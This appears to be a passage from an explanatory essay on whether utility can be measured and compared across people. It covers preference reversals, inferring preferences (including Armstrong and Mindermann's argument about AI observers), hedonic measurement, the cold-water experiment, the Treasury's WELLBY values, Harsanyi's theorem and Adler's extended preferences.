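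These people may not be making a mistake. Someone who picks B and wins nothing has given up a guaranteed million, and might reasonably feel worse than someone who picks D and wins nothing. If we treat these two ways of winning nothing as different outcomes, the preferences become consistent, much as Maurice's did once we distinguished one stay at home from another. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky asked people which answers were rational. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

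### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Preference reversals are harder to excuse. In an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic published in 1971, 173 students chose between pairs of bets with nearly equal average returns. One pair was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

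Later, the students imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the 173 students (73%) set a higher price on the riskier one. These bets were imaginary, but Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers playing for their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

The Allais choices raise doubts about the gaps between utilities, but these students didn't even have a stable order. They chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people naming a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust enough for the odds. This is plausible, and it suggests that the prices are less reliable evidence than the choices. But it is a theory about how the students think, and we need some such theory before we can say which of their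 answers shows what they want.

### Preferences and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They consider AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. To make the task as easy as possible, they suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer must still divide this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a "planner", which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases.

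Any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is very short. For whatever wants we like to attribute to the person, we can assume a planner that ignores them and produces the behaviour we observed. Three extreme accounts also fit everyone perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- The person is completely rational, and wants to do exactly what they do.
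- The person always does what they least want to do, and so wants the opposite of what they do.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and find that it doesn't help. Once a program describes the behaviour, adding any one of the extreme accounts takes only a little more code. A sensible account is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if we had a sensible account, it would be about as simple as its reverse, in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it.

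Two parts of this argument are less secure than the rest. The length of a program depends on the computer language, so the argument has to assume a "reasonable" one. The claim that a sensible account must be longer than the extreme ones has only informal support. But the result about reversed accounts doesn't depend on that claim. An observer who got the sign wrong would work to give people what they least want, which is much worse than not knowing the zero and unit of a utility scale.

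People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they couldn't have learned from observation alone. The simplest assumption, used in revealed preference theory, is that people always choose what they prefer. It gives the wrong answer whenever someone tries to do something and fails. A weaker assumption is that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for repeated mistakes in the same direction, like the students' prices. Some researchers specify particular biases in advance, such as shortsighted planning, and estimate them along with the preferences. Others start by assuming random errors and let a program adjust its model of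 how people plan to fit the behaviour.

Asking people what they want would usually help, but what they say is also behaviour, and to use it as evidence we have to assume something about when they are sincere and well informed. We can't tell from Mr X's ticket purchase alone whether he bought the ticket because he needs a car or because he overestimated his chances, but he could tell us. If we believe him, we can correct for a mistake about his chances without dismissing his desire for a car.

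## Can happiness and satisfaction be measured directly?

If utility means experienced utility, as it did for Bentham, choices are only indirect evidence of it. We learn little from Mr X's lottery ticket about how much he would enjoy owning a car. Asking people how they feel seems more direct. Economists and psychologists have developed several ways to do this, and the British government now assigns monetary values to the answers.

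### From Bentham's list to Edgeworth's machine

Bentham's procedure for adding up pleasures and pains, which later writers called the felicific calculus, listed what to take into account but provided no units. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham argued that people already reason this way about property. They value an estate more if they will own it for longer, are surer of getting it, or will get it sooner. But he admitted that nobody valuing an estate considers the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because this depends on what the owner does with it. Duration can be measured in years and certainty in odds, but intensity has no everyday unit.

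Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), tried to fill this gap. Edgeworth, an economist, thought that counting people was "an affair of census" and that clocks could take care of time, which left intensity as the hard part. He imagined a perfect instrument, the hedonimeter, that would record the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve on a moving sheet. The person's happiness between two times would then be the area between the curve and the zero line:

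H = ∫ u(t) dt

Here u(t) is the intensity of pleasure at time t, and pain counts as negative. An hour at intensity 3 followed by half an hour at −2 gives a total of 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 2. Edgeworth chose as his unit the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. The choice of unit matters most when comparing people. He admitted that such estimates were vague, but thought them no vaguer than the marks examiners give.

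Edgeworth also worried that clock time might be the wrong way to measure how long a feeling lasts. Thoughts and feelings seem to go by faster in some states, such as dreams, than in others. If one state has an intensity of 3 and another an intensity of 2, but the first flows twice as fast, perhaps they should score 6 and 2 for the same number of minutes. He decided this probably didn't matter much, because people would allow for the speed when they judged the intensity.

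### When can we add moments together?

Edgeworth took it for granted that the area under the curve was the right total. In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues worked out what has to be true for this to make sense. They start with "instant utility", how good or bad an experience is at a given moment, as the person reports it at the time. At first they assume only that these reports put moments in order and identify a neutral point, neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They then propose three conditions:

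1. Adding a neutral period to an experience makes it neither better nor worse.
2. Making any moment better never makes the whole experience worse.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole experience better.

With a technical assumption about continuity, these conditions hold if and only if we can rank experiences by

Total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where v is a function that turns each rating into an amount. It gives zero to neutral moments and never gives a better moment a lower value than a worse one.

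To see why v matters, suppose a patient rates the pain of one medical procedure at 8 out of 10 for 10 minutes, and the pain of another at 4 for 25 minutes. Multiplying ratings by minutes gives 80 and 100, so the longer procedure seems worse. But if 10 minutes at 8 is as bad as 30 minutes at 4, a minute at 8 counts three times as much as a minute at 4. The totals are then 30 and 25, and the shorter procedure is worse. We can use the raw ratings only if we add a fourth condition, which amounts to assuming that the steps on the scale are equal: raising the ratings of two experiences by the same number of points, for the same length of time, never changes which is better.

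The theorem doesn't determine how bad 10 minutes at an intensity of 8 is. Even with a hedonimeter, someone would still have to compare intensity with duration.

The third condition is the most demanding. Whether a strenuous walk is a good way to spend the afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the condition applies to feelings, not activities. If tennis has tired you out, you will rate the walk low, so the rating already includes the effect of the morning. This reply works for tiredness, but *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find experiences that are fully independent and whose ratings capture everything relevant. A safari, for example, also affects how much you later enjoy showing people the photographs. We can add those later pleasures to the total, but it is hard to say when the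 safari stops producing them.

The three conditions also imply that the order of moments doesn't matter. A holiday that starts badly and ends well is exactly as good as one with the same moments in reverse, unless the improvement itself feels good. A rating of 6 also has to mean the same thing every time the person gives it. Kahneman and colleagues accept that this probably doesn't hold across very different situations, such as infancy and adulthood.

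### The cold-water experiment

Even without knowing v, we can say that one experience is worse than another when it contains all the same pain plus more. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested whether people avoid the worse experience in such a case.

The experimenters recruited 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then left it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters gradually warmed the water to 15°C. This was still unpleasant, though less so for most students. Half did the short trial first and half the long one. Throughout both trials, they turned a dial to report their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and the experimenters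 let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial. Among the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it. Six of the other 11 chose the short trial. The experimenters repeated the study without the dial, in case it had drawn attention to particular moments, and 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

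The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past experience roughly by averaging its worst and last moments, regardless of how long it lasted. In both trials, discomfort had reached about 8.4 after 60 seconds. In the long trial, it then fell by about 2.7 on average. This gives a score of about 8.4 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, although the long one added half a minute of pain.

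Misjudging the time doesn't explain all of the students' choices. Six thought the long trial was shorter and nine reported no difference, but the other 17 knew it was longer, so at least seven students must have knowingly chosen the longer trial. One student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

According to the reports students made at the time, the long trial involved more pain, but most later remembered it as causing less discomfort overall, and their choices almost always matched their memories. An economist who defines utility by choice would have to say that the long trial had more utility for most of them. If utility means experienced utility, the long trial had less, and an experiment can refute the claim that people maximise utility.

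It is hard to believe that a better memory justified the students' choice of another 30 seconds in cold water, and Kahneman and colleagues found no sign that anyone had suffered longer for the sake of the memory. When people compare descriptions of a long and a short trial, they almost always choose the short one. The case for a better memory is stronger in medicine. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less bad. If that makes them more willing to come back for an examination they need, the extra minute might be worth it, but only because of its effect on their health.

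All these episodes were short, and people had little to do except endure them. The results don't show that people misremember a job or a marriage in the same way, but they are a reason to be careful with any question that requires people to sum up a long period of their lives.

### Satisfaction with life

Researchers can get closer to a hedonimeter by giving people a beeper that prompts them several times a day to record how they feel. But asking one question in a survey is much cheaper. Since April 2011, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has asked people in the UK, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". Separate questions ask how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, and whether the things they do are worthwhile.

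Satisfaction differs from the average height of Edgeworth's curve, because someone can be satisfied with a hard life, or have a pleasant week and still think their life is going badly. Harsanyi thought that people can observe their own satisfaction by introspection, and that it expresses how far their experiences and circumstances fulfil their actual preferences. On his view, measuring utility by satisfaction is equivalent to measuring it by those preferences.

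This matters in the town deciding about its holy day. A hedonimeter would register the seventy objectors' disapproval only to the extent that it distresses them. But the disapproval could also lower their answers to the life-satisfaction question, because they may think life is worse in a town that ignores its holy day. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which preferences count. Satisfaction also depends on what people believe. If the shops opened in secret, the objectors' preference would go unfulfilled but their answers wouldn't change, so Harsanyi's equivalence holds only for people who know the relevant facts about their circumstances.

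### The Treasury's £13,000

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) shows officials how to use these answers when they compare policies. The unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises each participant's satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is 0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 per participant in each year.

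The monetary values come from sources other than the satisfaction question. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the lower figure is meant to be consistent with the value the government already placed on a year of life in good health. The upper figure comes from academic estimates of people's willingness to pay for greater satisfaction.

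In a study of flooding for Anglian Water, researchers matched survey answers to flood records to estimate how much flooding lowered people's satisfaction. The Treasury converted their estimates into WELLBYs and put the harm from sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property. When researchers asked people hypothetical questions about reducing the risk of such floods, the figure was about £101,500. The Treasury suggests the gap may arise partly because the first method is based on floods people have experienced and the second on a reduction in risk they have to imagine. The satisfaction figure has an advantage here, since people are often bad at predicting how an event will affect them. But it is reliable only if the researchers ruled out other reasons why flooded households were less satisfied, and they accepted that they might not have done so completely.

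The town could in principle use the same method to make its decision. If opening the shops raised the satisfaction of the thirty by 0.1 points each for a year and lowered that of the seventy by 0.05 points each, the town would gain 3 WELLBYs and lose 3.5. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the net loss would be £6,500. In practice, effects this small would be impossible to detect among 100 people. The Treasury has little confidence in the method for minor changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema.

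This guidance is still in use. The Treasury published a new edition of the Green Book, its general guide to appraising policies, in February 2026. According to the London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, its analytical foundations remain consistent with earlier editions. On 23 June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. She cited the 2021 guidance and the new Green Book, and announced no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The ONS has also made life satisfaction one of seven headline measures of national wellbeing, which it plans to update every quarter.

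### What if the steps on the scale are uneven?

The Treasury notes that such studies typically assume that going from 3 to 4 adds as much utility as going from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same for everybody. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang challenged both assumptions in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019).

Suppose two people on one street both rate their satisfaction at 6, while on the next street one person answers 3 and the other 8. The first street has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But the answers might show only who is more satisfied, not by how much. If answers of 3, 6 and 8 correspond to satisfaction of 3, 6 and 12, everyone stays in the same order, but the averages become 6 and 7.5, and the second street's is higher.

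Two people who both answer 8 needn't be equally satisfied, so the true averages could be in the opposite order even when no relabelling could reverse the reported ones. If the first street's residents answered 6 and 8 and the second's answered 3 and 8, the first street would be ahead under any relabelling, but the second could still be more satisfied on average.

Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell curve, and using the answers to estimate its average, m, and standard deviation, s. Bond and Lang point out that this isn't enough either. If we stretch the scale exponentially, so that each step up is larger than the one before, the new average is e^(m + s²/2), which depends on the spread as well as the old average. A group with m = 1 and s = 1 is happier on average than one with m = 0.8 and s = 1.5 on the original scale, but after stretching,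 their averages are about 4.5 and 6.9. Whenever the spreads differ, a strong enough stretch at one end of the scale or the other will reverse the ranking. Using transformations they considered plausible, Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in all nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined.

We could avoid the problem by comparing medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however we relabel the scale. But a utilitarian has to add utilities, and we can't calculate their sum from the median.

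A better reply is that some relabellings are more believable than others. For the second street to overtake the first, each step between 6 and 8 has to be worth more than one and a half times as much as each step between 3 and 6, which is quite possible. If the second street had answered 3 and 7, the step from 6 to 7 would have to be worth more than three times as much as each step between 3 and 6, which is harder to accept. Large differences between groups are therefore safer to rely on than small ones, but we still need evidence about how people use the numbers.

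In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (2022), Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald tested whether people's numerical ratings of their feelings predict what they later do. They used about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia over several decades. A single number for how someone felt predicted their later actions better than a combined set of economic and social facts about them. People who gave low numbers were more likely to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, or to go to hospital. Each step down the scale went with a roughly similar increase in the chance of these outcomes.

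This makes it hard to dismiss the numbers as meaningless, but it doesn't prove that the steps are equal. We see only how answers relate to actions, and feelings could relate to both in the same uneven way. For example, if a given loss of satisfaction has a larger effect on people who are already unhappy, both on their answers and on their chance of leaving, the line relating answers to leaving could still be straight. It would be something of a coincidence for this to happen with jobs, partners and neighbourhoods alike, so the evidence counts in favour of roughly equal steps. But it also relies on what people do, and the students in the cold-water experiment acted on their memories, so a score that predicts divorce may reflect how someone remembers a marriage more than how they felt during it.

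### Correcting for how people use the numbers

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, one person's steps might be bigger than another's. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues developed a way to correct for this in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). Alongside the usual questions, they asked roughly 3,350 people "calibration questions" that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a patch of grey is.

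Suppose Ann rates three patches at 2, 5 and 8, while Ben rates the same patches at 4, 5 and 6. Ben seems to avoid the ends of the scale, and one of his points equals three of Ann's. If he rates his satisfaction with life in the same way, a 6 from him corresponds to an 8 from Ann. Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind, which were related to demographic characteristics. Correcting for them changed the results of some standard analyses but changed others little.

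This is an improvement because it replaces an assumption about how people use the scale with a measurement. But it assumes that Ben rates shades of grey and his own life in the same way, and he might be cautious about one and not the other. It also can't show that a life Ann rates at 8 contains as much welfare as one Ben rates at 8 after the correction, because it only adjusts how they report their feelings. Comparing the feelings themselves would require a further argument.

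### Thermometers

Edgeworth suggested that the study of pleasure might be where the study of heat was before it became an exact science. The comparison is encouraging, because people built good thermometers before they had a settled theory of heat.

The philosopher Hasok Chang recounts the history of thermometers in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early instruments showed only whether one thing was warmer than another. Makers later marked the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between them into equal degrees. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both points disagreed in between, and nobody could check which liquid expanded evenly without already knowing the temperature. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault devised a test that didn't depend on a theory. He checked whether thermometers of the same type still agreed with one another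 when he varied how they were made. Mercury thermometers disagreed when they were made with different kinds of glass. Air thermometers agreed more closely, so he preferred them. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based a temperature scale on the theory of heat only afterwards.

Happiness researchers can use a similar method. In one colonoscopy study, patients' later ratings of their discomfort correlated at 0.67 with their doctors' ratings. For another group of patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute, and the average of the worst and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later ratings. Agreement isn't always a sign of accuracy, though. Researchers compared reports made during an experience with reports made afterwards and found that people neglect how long the experience lasted. The doctors did this too, so their ratings agreed with the patients' partly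 because both groups made the same mistake.

Kahneman and colleagues use a closer comparison, the feeling of warmth. Someone who keeps each hand in a different pail of warm water will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold, even though one pail is warmer. They think pleasure has a similarly recognisable neutral point, which could serve as a natural zero. A thermometer can show that the pails differ in temperature, but not that the person is wrong about how their hands feel. Edgeworth saw this difference between physical and felt quantities, and concluded that the felt amount is what counts for pleasure. An instrument could show that someone had misreported a feeling, but if its reading differed from the feeling itself, the instrument would be wrong.

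Happiness also has no reference point like the boiling point of water. Thermometer makers could put two instruments in the same boiling water, but nobody can give Ann and Ben an experience that we know feels the same to both. Having them rate the same patches of grey can correct for differences in how they use numbers, but it can't show how strongly each of them feels.

Thermometer readings could converge because thermometers were all measuring the same thing, but pain felt at the time and pain remembered later are different things. With perfect measures of both, the long cold-water trial would still have involved more pain than the short one and been remembered as less unpleasant. Better instruments would only make that difference clearer, and someone would still have to decide whether to add up the pain or the memories.

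## Can the utilities of different people be put on one scale?

The holy day calculation counted a unit of utility for a shopper the same as a unit for an objector. Neither choices between gambles nor satisfaction surveys can justify this.

To see how much depends on it, take just one trader and one objector:

| | Shops open | Shops closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | 2 | 0 |
| Objector | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 |
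| Sum with the trader's numbers tripled | 6 | 3 |

The tripled numbers represent the same preferences, including those between gambles, but they reverse the result. Opening has the higher sum only if one of the trader's units is worth more than 1.5 of the objector's, so someone has to set an exchange rate between the two people's units.

### Robbins's objection

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that science can't put different people's utilities on one scale. He was criticising a popular argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value another pound less the more income they have, so a rich person values a pound less than a poor person does. Moving a pound from the rich person to the poor one would then raise total utility, as long as production didn't suffer. Robbins accepted that a person values extra pounds less as their income rises, but he thought no observation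 could support the next step, because it compares two people.

If we disagree about whether someone prefers one thing to another, Robbins said, we can ask them or watch what they do. But if A has £1,000 a year and B has £2,000, and each claims to get more satisfaction from the last pound, neither can look into the other's mind to check, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We couldn't show that this was false, even if we found it hateful. Robbins was willing to assume that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, because he thought modern societies that assume otherwise are unstable, but he denied that the assumption was a scientific finding.

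Bentham also had doubts about adding up different people's happiness. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes him as saying "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears." According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists accept Robbins's position.

Robbins was probably wrong to reject comparisons between people's utilities as unscientific because they need untestable assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we also need such assumptions to work out what one person wants, and we don't conclude that nobody knows what anyone wants. But Robbins's caste example is a good warning that a judgement about whose interests matter more can easily be mistaken for a measurement of how much people feel.

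### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published an argument for adding utilities that doesn't start by comparing people. It has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking of options satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, they rank equally for society.

The third is a version of the Pareto principle. A stronger version adds that if some people prefer one option and nobody prefers the other, the first ranks higher. Harsanyi proved that, under these premises, society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities:

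W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.6 for Ann, and a strawberry 0.7 for Bob. We also give society a scale on which two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. We want to know the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

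Consider two ways of using a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second lottery | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In either lottery, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Neither minds which lottery they face, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good for society. Two coconuts are worth 0, so the apple and strawberry together must be worth as much as Ann's apple alone plus Bob's strawberry alone.

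Next, we replace each fruit with a gamble. Ann finds an apple as good as a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob doesn't care, since he gets a coconut either way. If w is the social value of giving a banana to Ann alone and v is the social value of giving one to Bob alone, then Ann's apple is worth 0.6w and Bob's strawberry is worth 0.7v. The total is 0.6w + 0.7v, a weighted sum of their utilities.

An egalitarian might already object to the coin tosses. The second lottery always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better, whereas the first treats them more alike. If that matters to society, the lotteries aren't equally good, even though Ann and Bob are indifferent.

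The theorem also leaves the weights open. The same reasoning shows that w + v = 1, since two bananas score 1, but w could be 0.5 or 0.9. If there is only one banana, the choice of who gets it depends only on which weight is larger, which is the question Robbins said we couldn't answer. D'Aspremont and Mongin note that with only the weaker Pareto principle, a weight could even be negative, so that society would be better off the less a person got of what they wanted. The stronger version makes every weight positive. To make the weights equal, they add a symmetry condition, under which it makes no difference who has which utility. But this condition applies to the numbers, and someone still has to decide whether the trader's number is 2 or 6.

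We can set the weights on people's utilities if we can compare how well off they are, even without knowing by how much they differ. Suppose we can recognise when Ann and Bob are doing equally well and when they are doing equally badly. If it is just as good for Ann to do well and Bob badly as the other way round, then the step from badly to well must count the same for both. We can then choose weights that make those steps equal, but this method relies on comparisons between people.

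Harsanyi thought that anyone whose social preferences meet his premises must act as if they were comparing different people's utilities, much as a consistent gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities. That seems right, but someone who always favoured one person would also meet the premises.

Even with the right weights, the sum of people's utilities might not measure their total welfare. If everyone's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare, two people with 5 units of welfare each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. Society would prefer the equal outcome, although total welfare is the same in both. Under Harsanyi's premises, if people are risk-averse about their own welfare, society must also be averse to inequality in welfare.

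### What the Pareto principle brings in

Harsanyi meant the Pareto principle to make the social ranking depend only on individuals, not on the interests of a state or on what he called "impersonal cultural values". But if individuals want a cultural value upheld, it still affects the ranking through their preferences.

Suppose the traders don't mind whether they open on the holy day or the day after. The objectors wouldn't hear or feel anything on either day, but they disapprove of trading on the holy day. Nobody prefers the holy day and some people prefer the day after, so by the stronger Pareto principle, society must prefer the day after, solely because of a moralistic preference.

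When people's preferences conflict, the theorem attaches a weight to each person's whole utility function. To give full weight to an objector's dislike of noise and none to the same person's disapproval, the town would first have to replace that person's utility function. Harsanyi did something like this when he excluded antisocial preferences.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow Broome in stating the theorem in terms of what is good for people, which avoids the problem. Under the Pareto principle, an option then ranks higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. On this reading, the objectors' disapproval counts only if having their way is good for them.

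### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) illustrates another problem with the preference version. In its example, the people of a poor country, L, are deciding whether to have a bridge to a richer neighbour, and an international organisation will pay for it if they all agree. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they look forward to this. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience, because they think L is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one group has misjudged its effects. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and thinks it gives the organisation no reason to build.

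The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose each side gives winning a utility of 10, losing −20 and peace 0, and thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. Each then expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. But the first side gains on average only if its chance of winning is above two thirds, and the second only if the first side's chance is below one third, so no single probability gives both sides an expected gain.

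The town could easily make the same mistake. Everyone might support letting the shops open for just an hour on the holy day, the traders because they think longer hours will follow, and the objectors because they think it will end the demands.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that, under some technical conditions, the result fails when people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. No social ranking can then satisfy both the axioms and the stronger Pareto principle. Under a weaker principle that applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same option, society has to adopt either one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

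Mongin shows that the Pareto principle can still go wrong even if we apply it only when people agree about the probabilities and about which outcomes are better, because people may have different evidence. Two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each draws a white ball but doesn't see the other's. Both conclude that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd, since the other person probably drew a black one. An observer who hears both opinions and knows how the game works can infer that both balls were white, so the total is even.

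Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge is certain to destroy L's old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group of cynics welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, because they expect the poor to demand more political power. A group of sentimentalists regrets the first and welcomes the second. Both groups support the bridge on balance. In Mongin's view, an observer should have reasons for favouring the bridge, and the two groups have opposite reasons. This case is much less persuasive than the others, because both groups know exactly what they are getting and neither will be disappointed. People often agree to things for different reasons, as buyers and sellers do. The example does give us a reason to look at what people want from the bridge, but the war case is worse, because at least one side will be wrong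 about its own prospects.

### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi proposed that we find the missing exchange rate by imagining living other people's lives. He describes a life as a combination of a person's objective position and their attitudes. We ask whether we would rather be in the trader's position with the trader's attitudes or in the objector's position with the objector's attitudes. Preferences between lives described this way are called extended preferences.

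Because one observer ranks all the lives, we can put them on one vNM scale by offering the observer gambles between them. Suppose an observer gives these utilities:

| | Shops open | Shops closed |
|---|---|---|
| Being the trader | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Being the objector | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Opening the shops raises the trader's utility by 0.4 and lowers the objector's by 0.1. Harsanyi also thought that a moral judgement is what the observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone. The average utility is 0.75 with the shops open and 0.6 with them closed, so the observer should favour opening them.

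Harsanyi admitted that we can't completely escape our own biases. He compared the observer to a historian with strong political views who tries to be fair about the past, and he expected different observers to reach similar conclusions most of the time. But his theory requires them to agree, and there is no particular reason to think they would. Adler (2014) raises two further objections in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*.

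One problem is that some lives couldn't have been ours. Adler imagines Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to compare being Cleopatra with being Shakespeare. She arguably couldn't have been born in the first century BC, so she would be comparing two impossible situations. She could pretend to be Cleopatra, as an actor does, but what people enjoy in a story is a poor guide to what is good for anyone. She could instead leave out whatever is impossible for her, but that might include things that matter to how well Cleopatra's life went.

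The other objection is that an observer may prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Suppose two people commit the same crime, and only one goes to prison. An observer who believes in punishment might prefer to be the prisoner, although the prisoner is surely worse off. Similarly, a devout observer might prefer being the objector to being the trader only because they believe trading on a holy day is wrong. The moralistic preference would then affect the scale before anyone had decided whether to count such preferences.

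### Sympathy instead of empathy

Adler's alternative is for the observer to care about people instead of imagining being them. To compare two ways Cleopatra's life might have gone, Sue asks which she would want for Cleopatra if Cleopatra were the only person she cared about. Sue doesn't have to imagine being born in ancient Egypt, and her own views about punishment or holy days shouldn't affect her answer.

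This method doesn't work for comparing Cleopatra with Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time. Adler says Sue should judge directly which of them is better off. This looks circular, since it explains facts about welfare in terms of judgements about welfare. He replies that we can explain redness in a similar way, as whatever makes things look red to normal observers.

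The comparison with colour works best when observers agree. When they don't, Adler suggests treating one person as at least as well off as another only if every observer thinks so. If we apply the same rule to exchange rates, we may still reach a decision. Suppose all observers think one of the trader's units is worth between two and four of the objector's. Opening the shops is then worth between 4 and 8 of the objector's units, and closing them is worth 3, so the observers all favour opening even if they disagree about the rate. If their estimates range from one to three, the method gives no answer.

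One stubborn observer could prevent many comparisons. Robbins's caste member, for example, would never agree that a poor person of a lower caste gains more from a pound than a rich person of his own caste. Adler wants observers to be well informed and to think clearly, which might exclude the caste member if his opinion rests on false beliefs. Adler's proposal seems the most promising, because the judgements it depends on are explicit. But it doesn't answer Robbins's objection, since he never denied that people make such judgements.

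### Giving everyone the same range

We could avoid these judgements by stretching or shrinking everyone's utilities to fit the same range. Each person's worst option gets 0, their best gets 1, and the rest go in between:

scaled utility = (u − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

This uses only each person's own preferences, and nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly than everyone else. But it also removes real differences in how much people need things. Suppose Carla is in agony and needs medicine, Dan would quite like a softer chair, and there is only enough money for one of them. Assume that we somehow know their true gains:

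| | True gain | Gain after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Carla gets the medicine | 100 | 1 |
| Dan gets the chair | 1 | 1 |

The medicine and the chair now tie. If a third person would also like to sit in the chair, the chair wins 2 to 1.

With only two options, this method is the same as a majority vote. In the town, opening the shops gives each of the thirty a gain of 1 and each of the seventy a loss of 1, so the shops stay closed however much the thirty need them.

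We could reduce the problem by scaling each person's utility from the worst life a person might lead to the best, instead of from the worst available option to the best. The chair might then raise Dan from 0.700 to 0.701, while the medicine raises Carla from 0.2 to 0.7. This is much more sensible, but it assumes that the best possible life is equally good for everyone and the worst equally bad. Robbins would say that we have no evidence for that. The decision would also depend on which lives we consider possible, even though nobody is choosing between those lives.

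### Giving everyone the same variance

The range depends only on a person's best and worst options. To take every option into account, we could give everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how far numbers spread around their average. To do this, we subtract each person's average utility from each of their utilities, then divide by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

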